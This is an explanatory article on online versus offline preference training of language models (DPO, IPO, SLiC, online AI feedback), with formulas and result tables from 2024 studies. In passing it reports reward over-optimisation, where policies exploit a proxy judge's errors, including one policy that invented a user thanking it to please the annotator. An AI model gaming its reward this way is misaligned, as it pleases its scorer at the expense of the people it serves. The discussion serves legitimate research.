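# The performance gap between online and offline preference training in Google DeepMind's 2024 studies

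## Preference training and the source of the responses

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, when the model can already write fluent answers. Developers train it to write more of the kind of response people like and fewer of the kind they reject. They use preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one a person or another model judged better. In offline training, developers collect and rank the pairs beforehand and don't change them during training. In online training, the model writes new responses as training goes on, and a judge ranks them as they are produced.

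Offline training is simpler and cheaper than online training, and by 2024 it was becoming more popular. Three Google DeepMind papers that year examined what it loses in comparison. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned three offline methods into online ones. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) worked out what one of those online versions optimises. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of training under controlled conditions, found that online training performed better, and tested a list of possible reasons.

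### A reward model, then reinforcement learning

Preference training starts with a model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). For any prompt x, the model assigns a probability to every possible response y. Researchers call this distribution a policy and write it π(y|x). The SFT model also serves as a fixed point of comparison throughout training, called the reference policy, π_ref.

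The older route from pairs to a better policy has two stages, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out before proposing to replace them. Labellers look at two responses from the SFT model and pick one. Developers then train a reward model, often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number r(x, y). They assume that the labellers' choices depend only on the difference between two rewards:

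P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, converts the difference between two responses' rewards into the probability that one is preferred. Equal rewards give even odds, and a difference of 2 gives the higher-reward response an 88% chance. Training fits the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Tang and colleagues used a related preference model, which takes both responses together and outputs the probability that one beats the other.

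In the second stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses that the trained policy writes, and it is zero when the two policies agree. If the reference policy gives two possible answers a probability of 0.5 each, and training shifts them to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.19. The constant β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those in its training data, and because the policy might otherwise collapse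 onto a few high-scoring answers.

### Training on the pairs directly

The two-stage route is laborious: it needs several models, and the policy has to keep generating text during training. Direct methods drop the reward model. Their derivation starts from the fact that the penalised objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Nobody can compute this policy outright, because turning the products into probabilities means summing over every possible response. But the formula also runs backwards. Any policy is the best policy for some reward, namely

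r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. Developers can therefore fit the policy to the preference pairs as if it were the reward model, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

What DPO and its relatives act on is the margin of a pair. With y_w for the winning response and y_l for the losing one, the margin is

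h = log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

The margin h is the amount by which training has increased the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's. Before the first update, the policy equals the reference policy and h is 0. A margin of 2 means that the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's has grown by a factor of e², about 7.4. Since h is a difference, it can grow even when the winner becomes less probable, as long as the loser's probability falls by a larger factor.

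The three direct methods in the DeepMind papers differ only in the loss they assign to a given margin. The table shows this loss for one pair when β = 0.1.

| Method | Loss for one pair | h = 0 | h = 2 | h = 5 | h = 7 | h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βh) | 0.693 | 0.598 | 0.474 | 0.403 | 0.263 |
| IPO | (h − 1/(2β))² | 25 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 49 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − βh) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

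*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, introduced IPO (identity preference optimisation). IPO has a target margin of 1/(2β), which is 5 here. A margin of 2 gives a loss of 9, and the update pushes the margin up. A margin of 7 gives a loss of 4, and the update pushes it back down. DPO's loss falls from 0.598 to 0.403 between the same two margins and keeps falling beyond them, so its upward push weakens as the margin grows but never stops. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) pushes the margin up with constant force until it reaches 1/β, here 10, after which the pair produces no further updates.

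Whether a loss has a target margin matters most when each pair of responses has only one vote. Suppose judges would prefer one response to another four times in five. With many votes on that pair and β = 0.1, DPO's average loss would be lowest at a margin of about 13.9 and IPO's at 3. With only one vote, the judges look unanimous. IPO's loss is then lowest at a margin of 5, but DPO's keeps falling as the margin grows, so only the length of training and the model's own limits hold the DPO policy near its starting point. Calandriello and colleagues make the same point more generally, that IPO's squared loss ties the policy to the reference policy and DPO's loss on a finite dataset does not. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) observes a drawback of IPO, which is that every pair gets the same target, so the push is too strong on near-ties and too weak on clear wins.

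*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the use of SLiC with human feedback. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Tianqi Liu and colleagues, 2023) then added the division by reference probabilities. On summaries of Reddit posts, with the same kind of pairs, the original loss, without this division, did slightly better on the reward model that had guided training (93.4% against 92.8%) and slightly worse with a separate automatic judge (69.3% against 70.8%). *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) later showed that DPO, IPO and SLiC belong to one family of losses that apply a convex function to βh.

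The value of β does not carry over from one method to another. Guo and colleagues used 0.1 for DPO, 1.0 for IPO and 0.002 for SLiC, so their IPO runs aimed at a margin of 0.5 and their SLiC loss went flat only at 500. The baseline IPO runs of Tang and colleagues used 0.1 and aimed at 5. (Their main text prints the target as β/2. That must be a slip, because they also state that a larger β regularises more strongly, and the general formula in their appendix gives 1/(2β).)

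### Who wrote the responses

All three losses take a winning and a losing response as given, and either response can come from any source. The choice of source is separate from the choice of reference policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes this distinction explicit for IPO, whose solution depends on the judge's preferences, the reference policy and the distribution that supplies the responses.

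In an appendix, Guo and colleagues define training as online if the policy at training step t, π_t, writes both responses and a judge ranks them during training. The judge may be a person, a reward model or a language model instructed to compare answers. They define training as offline if the responses come from a policy ρ, which may differ from π_t, and developers collected them and their rankings before training.

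Whether training is on-policy or off-policy depends only on which model generated the responses. Training is on-policy if π_t generated both responses and off-policy otherwise. Even a file of responses from the SFT model is on-policy only until the first update, because the update changes the model in training. Offline training is therefore off-policy in practice, while the reinforcement learning stage of the two-stage route is normally both online and on-policy. Online training can still be partly off-policy, for instance when developers mix fresh responses with old ones.

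Guo and colleagues separate two mismatches between the dataset and the policy. The initial shift is the difference between ρ, the source of the responses, and π_0, the model at the start of training. The gradual shift is the difference between π_0 and π_t, the model at step t, and it grows as training proceeds. To reduce the initial shift when the original SFT model is not available, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning the starting model on the winning responses, which brings it closer to ρ. Preparing the model this way cannot remove the gradual shift, because the policy has to change to improve.

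Guo and colleagues tested whether a model gives another model's responses lower probability than its own. They took summaries from GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, and had Google's PaLM 2-S write others for the same prompts. GPT-2 Large gave the PaLM 2-S summaries clearly lower probability than its own, whether its own had been preferred or rejected. This is good evidence for the initial shift between two quite different models, but it doesn't measure the gradual shift during training. Zhao and colleagues, however, presented the ability to learn from feedback on another model's responses as a strength of SLiC.

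A mismatch remains in online training too. The policy π_t trains on its own responses, but the reward model that scores them was trained on responses from ρ, and π_t's responses become less like ρ's as training continues.

### Over-optimisation

Optimising a policy too far against an imperfect reward model can make its responses worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its rankings, optimised policies against the proxies, and measured the gold score. As KL divergence grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. The fall is called over-optimisation, and it occurs when the policy starts to exploit the proxy's mistakes. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d(a − b log d), where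 d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. In their runs, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence and acted much like stopping early, although they caution that this result may depend on the settings.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits these direct methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Tang and colleagues also saw performance rise and then fall in both their online and offline runs.

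Gains from additional preference data grow slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence from the reference policy or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They tested between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a range over which the logarithm only doubles. A developer with few comparisons therefore soon stops benefiting from moving further from the reference policy.

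KL divergence is also a limited measure of optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n responses, and they advised against using it to compare amounts of optimisation across methods. Tang and colleagues use it as a common budget for online and offline training. Their two arms share a loss function, so the comparison is safer than one between unrelated methods, but the warning still applies to some degree.

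### Why the gap is a puzzle

In ordinary reinforcement learning, online learners are expected to do better because they get new feedback. A chess program that plays its own games, for example, gets the result of each one, which adds to what it could learn from a file of old games. Online preference training usually lacks this advantage. As Tang and colleagues point out, its judge is a model trained on the same pairs that the offline method uses directly. No person has looked at the new responses the judge ranks, so its rankings are extrapolated from those pairs.

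Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a reward model computed from a set of pairs can lose information about what people prefer but cannot add any, and neither can sampling from the policy. They also prove that, under idealised assumptions, training through a reward model and training directly on the pairs produce the same policy. The ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derive supports a similar conclusion, since it applies to any policy built from a given set of comparisons, however developers use them. Their stylised model assumes independent, normally distributed rewards, and a shared ceiling does not guarantee that both methods get equally close to it. Still, on these arguments, using a reward model looks like wasted effort.

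The puzzle is weaker in some experiments than in others. Guo and colleagues, whose human raters chose the online versions about 66% of the time, mostly trained the smallest PaLM 2 model with the largest one as judge. The larger model's judgements added information that the offline dataset did not contain, which could by itself explain part of the gap. Tang and colleagues removed this advantage by having one large model rank all the pairs in place of human labellers, then training both the offline policy and the online method's preference model on those rankings. The policy and the preference model had 770 million parameters each. The online policies still reached higher peak performance on all four datasets.

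## Online AI feedback and its results

Human labellers cannot rank hundreds of thousands of responses while a training run is producing them, so Guo and colleagues used a language model as the annotator. Their method, online AI feedback (OAIF), keeps the direct losses and changes only the source of the preference pairs.

### One training step

Each step of the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Draw a prompt from the training set.
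2. Have the current policy write two responses to it.
3. Ask the annotator which response is better.
4. Put the winner and the loser into the DPO, IPO or SLiC loss and update the policy.

The updated policy then writes the responses for the next step.

The annotator receives a description of what makes a good response, then the prompt and the two responses, numbered 1 and 2. Guo and colleagues take the probabilities it assigns to answering "1" and "2" and rescale them to sum to one. Language models often favour one position regardless of the responses' content, so the annotator evaluates each pair twice, with the order swapped, and Guo and colleagues average each response's two probabilities. If response A gets a probability of 0.7 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the average is 0.55 and A wins narrowly. With a single query, the winner would have depended on the order. The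 loss uses only which response won, so a win at 0.55 counts as much as one at 0.95.

The policy's parameters affect the loss both by setting the probabilities of the two responses and by determining which responses the policy writes. Guo and colleagues ignore the second effect. They treat the responses and the ranking as fixed data when computing the gradient, so each update is exactly what the offline method would make on the same pair. The annotator can therefore be any model that can follow a prompt. The method is easy to add to existing software. Hugging Face includes it in a widely used open-source training library as the *Online DPO Trainer* and credits it to Guo and colleagues' paper.

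### What human raters preferred

The policy in most of the experiments was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest model in a family that Google released in 2023, and the annotator was PaLM 2-L, the largest. One of the three tasks was to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), and the other two were to give helpful replies and harmless replies in conversations collected by the AI company Anthropic. The offline versions trained on the human preference labels in these datasets. Human raters then compared the results, and Gemini Pro, a later Google model, made further comparisons.

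| Task | Loss | Preferred online | No preference | Preferred offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | DPO | 63.74% | 28.57% | 7.69% |
| Summarisation | IPO | 64.81% | 31.48% | 3.71% |
| Summarisation | SLiC | 71.43% | 26.98% | 1.59% |
| Helpfulness | DPO | 58.60% | 21.20% | 20.20% |
| Harmlessness | DPO | 60.26% | 35.90% | 3.84% |

The samples were probably small. The percentages in the first row match 58 wins, 26 ties and 7 losses out of 91 prompts, and every other row also fits a total below 100. A result of 58 wins to 7 losses leaves little doubt that online DPO was better, but samples of this size are too small to show whether SLiC gained more than DPO from online feedback.

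Guo and colleagues also compared online DPO with the two-stage method, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the labels and RLAIF when a language model does. Raters comparing summaries from four models picked online DPO's as the best 58% of the time, against the 25% expected by chance.

Offline DPO's win rate against the SFT model on summarisation dropped sharply around step 3,500, while online DPO's kept rising. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. Repeated data may have contributed. They mention that 2,000 steps use about 256,000 samples, or 128 per step. If the offline run used the same batch size, it had processed about 450,000 pairs by step 3,500 from a dataset of fewer than 100,000, so it had trained on each pair several times, while the online run trained on new pairs throughout.

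### Length and the annotator's instructions

Online DPO wrote much longer responses than the other methods, and both human raters and language models tend to favour long answers. To check whether length explained the result, Guo and colleagues grouped the responses by length and compared average quality scores within each group. Online DPO scored higher than the other methods at the same length. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the control is imperfect because responses of equal length from two models may answer different prompts.

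Changing the annotator's instructions directly changed the length of the policy's responses. On the helpfulness task, the researchers trained two more policies with annotators told to favour "helpful and short" or "helpful and very short" responses.

| Annotator's instruction | Average length (tokens) | Human quality score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | about 120 | 4.08 |
| Helpful and short | about 90 | 3.72 |
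| Helpful and very short | about 40 | 3.26 |

Even the shortest responses were slightly better than those of the SFT model, where training began, which scored 3.19. Changing the goal in the same way with RLHF would have required new labels and a new reward model.

The online runs also had an advantage because Guo and colleagues could edit the annotator's instructions, while the offline runs had to use the criteria the original labellers had applied. In early experiments on helpfulness, the policy learned to add an invented reply in which the user thanked it. Guo and colleagues fixed this by telling the annotator to count such responses as unhelpful. For harmlessness, they told the annotator to look for responses that were both helpful and harmless, with harmlessness taking priority.

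### Two changes at once

In the online DPO runs, the current policy generated the responses and PaLM 2-L ranked them, while the offline runs used responses from other models, ranked by people. The performance gap could therefore come from training on the current policy's own responses, from better labels, or from both.

In an earlier Google study, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues trained one reward model on human labels and another on PaLM 2-L's labels for the same pairs, then used each to train a PaLM 2-XS policy. Human raters preferred the policy trained with AI labels 50% of the time on summarisation and 52% of the time on helpfulness. In the harmlessness test, they rated 88% of its responses harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained with human labels.

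Replacing the human labels with PaLM 2-L's would therefore probably not have helped offline DPO much on summarisation or helpfulness, but it might well have helped on harmlessness. This inference is indirect because Lee and colleagues used the labels to train a small reward model, which may have blurred differences in quality that DPO would have picked up. Guo and colleagues did not report the direct test of running offline DPO on the old pairs with PaLM 2-L's labels. Tang and colleagues later removed the problem by using the same source of labels for online and offline training.

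### Smaller annotators

Guo and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with smaller models as annotators. The table gives online DPO's win rates as judged by Gemini Pro. The last column comes from Lee and colleagues, who measured how often each size of model agreed with human labellers on which of two summaries was better.

| Annotator | Against SFT | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF | Agreement with humans |
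|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.31% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.44% | 62.7% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.93% | 46.71% | 52.45% | 63.89% | 73.8% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.24% | 82.12% | 82.38% | 87.46% | 78.0% |

With an annotator the same size as the policy, online DPO lost to offline DPO about two times in three. Fresh responses did not make up for poor rankings. More surprisingly, online DPO was also slightly behind with PaLM 2-S as the annotator (middle row), although PaLM 2-S looks roughly as reliable as a human labeller, given that people agree with one another on these summaries about 73–77% of the time.

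The agreement figures probably overstate how well the annotators performed during training. Lee and colleagues measured agreement only on pairs where the labellers had been confident. In online training, both responses come from the same policy, and the responses become harder to tell apart as the policy improves.

Human raters also saw a smaller difference than Gemini Pro did. They gave online DPO with the smallest annotator an average score of 3.41, against 3.46 for offline DPO and 3.38 for RLHF. By these scores, online DPO produced a policy about as good as those trained on human labels, even though the annotator ranking its fresh responses agreed with people less than two-thirds of the time.

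In a further experiment on helpfulness, Guo and colleagues used PaLM 2-S as the policy and the smaller PaLM 2-XS as the annotator. In comparisons judged by Gemini Pro, online DPO beat offline DPO 59.44% of the time with this annotator and 89.26% of the time with PaLM 2-L. So online training can outperform offline training without an annotator stronger than the policy, at least on this task. However, online training also lengthened helpfulness responses considerably, and these win rates are not adjusted for length.

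Gemini Pro may also be biased as a judge, since it comes from the same company as the annotators. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much judges favour models trained on data from related models. They fine-tuned separate copies of one model on responses from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, then had both of those models judge the results. The bias score, which measures how much each judge inflated the win rate of the copy trained on its own responses, averaged 23.6%. It fell to 2.8% when older models from the same two companies were the judges, and to 5.2% when the original judges supplied preference labels for DPO instead of responses.

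Gemini Pro's relation to PaLM 2-L resembles the cases with low scores, so the bias was probably small. Online training might increase it, because the annotator influences the policy at every step, whereas Li and colleagues used a fixed set of pairs. The bias would favour online DPO, so it cannot explain why online DPO lost with a small annotator, but it may have slightly inflated the 82.12% in the bottom row.

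### Asking the annotator or a reward model

In the online runs, PaLM 2-L ranked the new responses directly, whereas in RLAIF it only labeled the pairs used to train the reward model.

To test whether this mattered, Guo and colleagues ran online DPO with RLAIF's reward model as the judge. The resulting policy was better than RLAIF's, which suggests that DPO used the same judge more effectively than reinforcement learning did. But it won less than 30% of the time against online DPO with PaLM 2-L as a live annotator in Gemini Pro's evaluations. Both policies trained on their own fresh responses, so the difference must come from the judge.

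Guo and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the responses the reward model was trained on and the policy's newer ones. The reward model's size may also be a reason. Guo and colleagues followed the training procedures of Lee and colleagues, who built their reward models from PaLM 2-XS, so the model that scored responses in place of PaLM 2-L was probably much smaller. It is therefore hard to accept Guo and colleagues' conclusion that online DPO and RLAIF received AI feedback of the same quality and differed only in how they learned from it. Their own experiment shows that changing the judge made a large difference.

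Lee and colleagues had compared two methods using models of the same size. In one, PaLM 2-XS labelled pairs of responses, and a reward model learned from the labels. In the other, PaLM 2-XS scored each new response directly, from 1 to 10. Human raters preferred the policy trained on direct scores 60% of the time. Live judging seems to help even without a larger judge, although this comparison also changed the feedback from preferences to scores.

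These experiments suggest that the large gap in the main results depended on both fresh responses and a strong model ranking them during training. When the response pairs were old, PaLM 2-L's labels were no better than human labels in two of the three tasks. In summarisation, fresh responses ranked by a weak annotator produced worse results than offline training.

### A critic stronger than the teacher

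Sharma, Keh and colleagues posted *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) two weeks after Guo and colleagues' paper, and questioned what AI feedback was contributing at all. They distinguished the teacher, which writes the responses used for supervised fine-tuning, from the critic, which later ranks responses. In popular open datasets the teacher was GPT-3.5 and the critic was the stronger GPT-4, so the feedback may only have been making up for a weak teacher.

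One study fine-tuned several open models on a teacher model's responses to 10% of the prompts, then ran DPO on the other 90% with GPT-4 or Claude as critic. With GPT-3.5 as teacher, the feedback stage could raise the win rate by more than 10 percentage points, but fine-tuning on the critic's own responses to all the prompts did as well or better. When the critic was also the teacher, the feedback stage added little or nothing. The critic also judged the final models, which should have favoured the ones trained on its preferences.

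Guo and colleagues' summarisation experiment fits this pattern fairly well. Their SFT model had learned from summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts. These were not very good, and Lee and colleagues' raters preferred RLAIF's summaries to them 79% of the time. The experiment did not include a PaLM 2-XS model fine-tuned on summaries by PaLM 2-L. Without that comparison, the 95.24% win rate over the SFT model doesn't show that using PaLM 2-L to rank summaries worked better than imitating its summaries would have. A stronger annotator can't account for the whole gain, though, because online DPO still beat the SFT model 82.31% of the time with PaLM 2-XS as annotator.

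The objection is weaker against the gap between online and offline DPO, since both started from the same SFT model. It still partly applies, because only the online runs included rankings from PaLM 2-L, which could have made up for what the Reddit summaries lacked.

Sharma and colleagues also did not test online training. They collected their pairs once, each with one response from the teacher and one from the SFT model, and ran offline DPO. Their explanation for the poor results gives a reason to expect online training to do better. They simulated a problem with 100 possible answers, in which the teacher's answers centred on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Ranking the student's answers helped less than copying the teacher's, because the student hardly ever produced a very good answer for the ranking to reinforce. An online student's answers improve during training,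 so later rankings can compare better ones.

One of their results suggests that the source of the responses matters less than Guo and colleagues supposed. They swapped the preference data of two models, Llama 7B and Mistral 7B. Mistral's win rate was 71.1% with data built from its own responses and 68.5% with data built from Llama's. Llama's win rate was 45.0% with its own data and 47.6% with Mistral's. With standard errors of about 1.7 points, neither difference is clear. But if they kept their usual design, half the responses in each dataset came from the teacher, which would have made the datasets more alike. The swap also didn't test responses collected throughout training.

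Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their conclusion to human feedback. People can often recognise a better answer than they would take the trouble to write, so human rankings may add something that human-written examples lack.

### Scores instead of preferences

In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) repeated Guo and colleagues' comparison using open models. They trained Qwen2-7B on the same three tasks, with the much larger Qwen2-72B-Instruct as annotator and GPT-4-Turbo as judge. The table shows win rates against the starting model, averaged over three runs, with the average response length in characters in brackets.

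| Method | Summarisation | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, human labels | 67.17% (160) | 81.34% (275) | 77.91% (115) |
| Online DPO, AI preferences | 78.47% (207) | 89.77% (654) | 83.55% (45) |
| Online PPO, AI scores | 65.87% (146) | 72.86% (185) | 82.19% (29) |
| Direct advantage regression, AI scores | 98.27% (250) | 92.67% (362) | 85.84% (51) |

Online DPO again beat offline DPO on every task, by 6 to 11 points. The original confound remains because the offline runs used human labels and the online runs used labels from a larger model. On the helpfulness task, the online responses were also more than twice as long as the offline ones. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also trained online but did worse than offline DPO on two of the tasks, so collecting responses online did not guarantee a better policy.

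The main proposal of He and colleagues was to stop reducing the annotator's judgement to a winner and a loser. In direct advantage regression, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, and the annotator gives each one a score. A response's advantage, A, is its score minus the average for that prompt, rescaled to a common spread. The policy then trains on its own responses by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with each response weighted by

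(π_ref/π_t)^(α/(α+β)) × exp(A/(α+β))

The first factor gives less weight to responses that have become more probable than they were under the reference policy, and the second gives more weight to responses that scored above average. The constants α and β control how close the new policy stays to the reference policy and to the current policy. In tests on helpfulness, the best settings were a sum of 0.05 for α and β and a cap of 20 on the weight. With these settings, and ignoring the first factor, a response only 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches the cap, and one 0.15 below average gets a weight of 0.05. In practice, the method is close to training only on above-average responses. This may be why a simpler baseline, fine-tuning repeatedly on the best of several responses, did almost as well on summarisation (98.07%), though with much longer summaries.

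Scores also matched human judgements better than direct comparisons. Qwen2-72B-Instruct agreed with human labels on 74.97% of summary pairs when it scored the two summaries separately, and on 71.35% when it compared them. Part of this advantage may come from how He and colleagues handled position bias. They averaged the agreement rate over both orders of presentation, whereas Guo and colleagues averaged the annotator's probabilities before choosing a winner, which cancels a constant bias towards one position. The methods that learned from scores also needed three to five times fewer annotations than the online versions of DPO, IPO and SLiC.

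### Written feedback from a scarce expert

Guo and colleagues needed about 256,000 samples before the policy's behaviour visibly changed, far too many for a human expert to judge. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, looked for a way to consult the expert less often. Their policy trains against a low-compute proxy judge built from the same small model as the policy. The expert periodically writes detailed assessments of the policy's latest responses, which the researchers use to update the proxy.

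Stronger language models served as the experts. Claude Opus 4.1 assessed short stories written by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 assessed plans that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for AI safety experiments. Ye and Benton measured success as a share of the improvement a policy made when trained directly on the expert's scores.

With a fixed proxy, the policy quickly over-optimised, and even at its best point it achieved only 8% of the possible improvement for stories and 39% for experiment plans. When the proxy was regularly fine-tuned on the expert's new assessments, the policy achieved all of the improvement in both tasks, with 3 times fewer expert samples for stories and 10 times fewer for plans. For stories, achieving about 80% of the improvement needed up to 20 times fewer samples. Putting the expert's guidance in the proxy's prompt, without fine-tuning, achieved at most about 35% of the improvement.

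Ye and Benton also trained a proxy for stories on the expert's numerical scores alone, with as much data as the most successful version and the same regular updates. It agreed well with the expert again after each update, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps. A proxy that had learned to reproduce the expert's reasoning held up for much longer. These results complicate the explanation given by Guo and colleagues, who blamed the weakness of RLAIF's reward model on its age and suggested that regular retraining could help. However, Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and their expert was a language model, which is likely to be more consistent than a person.

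## How on-policy sampling changes the training objective

In Guo and colleagues' method, each online update is identical to the offline method's update on the same pair of responses. Over a whole training run, however, the source of the responses can change the policy that IPO trains toward, even with unlimited data and a perfect judge. Calandriello and colleagues showed in March 2024 that the target under online sampling is the solution of a game in which the policy plays against itself.

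### The offline target depends on who wrote the dataset

Offline IPO looks for the policy π that maximises

P(π beats ρ) − τ × KL(π, π_ref)

Here ρ is again the source of the dataset's responses, or its author, and P(π beats ρ) is the probability that a judge prefers a response from π to one from ρ. The constant τ sets the strength of the KL penalty, as β does in DPO. This is the reinforcement learning objective with a response's win rate against the author in place of its reward, so it has the same kind of exact solution. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derived it when they introduced IPO (∝ means "is proportional to"):

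π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(P(y beats ρ)/τ)

This policy usually improves on the author, although the penalty can hold it below an author that is much better than the reference policy.

The IPO loss uses only a winner and a loser for each pair, but averaging over many comparisons brings in win rates. With τ = 0.1, each win pulls a response's margin over its opponent towards 5 and each defeat pulls it towards −5, so if A beats B nine times in ten, the average target is 4. A response that meets several opponents settles at a compromise between such averages, weighted by how often the sampling policy generated each opponent.

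Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives them equal probability. Judges prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 60% of the time. If the sampling policy, which generates the training responses, nearly always produces B, then A's win rate against that policy is 0.9, B's is 0.5 (against itself) and C's is 0.4. Dividing by τ = 0.1 gives exponents of 9, 5 and 4, so the optimal policy makes A e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as B. The table shows the optimal policy for each sampling policy, with the online result in the last row.

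| Who writes the responses | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| An author who nearly always writes A | 27% | <1% | 73% |
| An author who nearly always writes B | 98% | 2% | <1% |
| An author who nearly always writes C | 9% | 67% | 24% |
| The current policy (online IPO) | 39% | 13% | 48% |

The judges and the reference policy are the same in every row, but the trained policy favours a different response depending on which sampling policy wrote the dataset. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the loss has a single optimum only if the sampling policy can produce every response that the reference policy can. If response C never appeared in the dataset, the loss would not determine its probability.

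The preferences in this example form a cycle, which can arise even when every individual judge is consistent. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) describe three equally large groups of people comparing three responses. Each group has a firm opinion about one pair of responses and none about the other two pairs. Together, the groups can prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each two-thirds of the time.

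The sampling policy can also affect the result when preferences contain no cycle. Suppose judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. A is the best response, but B has the higher win rate against C. If the sampling policy nearly always produces C, offline IPO puts about 94% of its probability on B and 5% on A, while online IPO would put about 63% on A. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that for any number of responses above two, there are preferences without cycles for which the choice of sampling policy can move the best response to any rank except last.

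Under the Bradley–Terry model, the sampling policy doesn't change how IPO ranks responses, but it does change how strongly IPO favors one over another. Suppose one good response beats another 60% of the time and beats a bad one 99% of the time. Bradley–Terry then implies that the second good response beats the bad one 98.5% of the time. If the sampling policy mostly produces the bad response, the two good ones have almost equal win rates, and the optimal policy makes the first only about 1.05 times as probable as the second. If the sampling policy mostly produces either of the good ones, the ratio is about 2.7. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves a general version of this for cases with a few good responses and many poor ones. Sampling more often from the better responses widens the gaps between their probabilities but makes the output less varied.

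With only two possible responses, A and B, the difference between their win rates against the author is always P(A beats B) − ½, whatever mixture of the two the author writes. The difference can depend on that mixture only when there are three or more possible responses.

### The policy as its own opponent

Online IPO replaces the author with the current policy. Calandriello and colleagues show that the updates stop, on average, when the policy satisfies

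π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(P(y beats π)/τ)

The policy now appears on both sides of the formula, so a solution is a fixed point. In the three-response example, one such policy produces A 39% of the time, B 13% and C 48%. Against responses sampled from this policy, A wins about 50% of the time, B 39% and C 53%, and putting these win rates into the formula gives the same policy again.

Munos and colleagues had already studied this condition as the solution of a game. Two players each choose a policy, and a player's payoff is the probability that its response beats its opponent's, minus τ times the KL divergence of its own policy from the reference policy, plus τ times the same divergence for its opponent's policy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in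 which both players use the same policy. Calandriello and colleagues show in Proposition 4.1 that this policy is the solution of online IPO.

The online solution, an equilibrium, is harder to exploit than the offline solutions. A policy that always produces C would beat the 98%-A policy about 60% of the time, and one that always produces A would beat the 67%-B policy about 74% of the time. No policy can beat the equilibrium more than about 53% of the time. On preferences alone, however, the equilibrium only draws with the 98%-A policy. It comes out ahead because that policy has a much larger KL penalty.

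Proposition 4.2 relates online IPO to self-play in their training updates as well as their final policies. In self-play, the policy takes a small step to increase its payoff against a frozen copy of itself. Calandriello and colleagues prove that online IPO's average update points in the same direction. The proof needs on-policy responses because it uses the fact that the gradient of log π averages to zero over responses drawn from π. For responses from another source, that average is generally not zero, so extra terms remain in the update.

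Individual updates still differ because online IPO adjusts the probabilities of both responses in a pair, while Munos and colleagues' policy-gradient version of self-play adjusts only one. Calandriello and colleagues give a condition under which adjusting both makes the updates less noisy.

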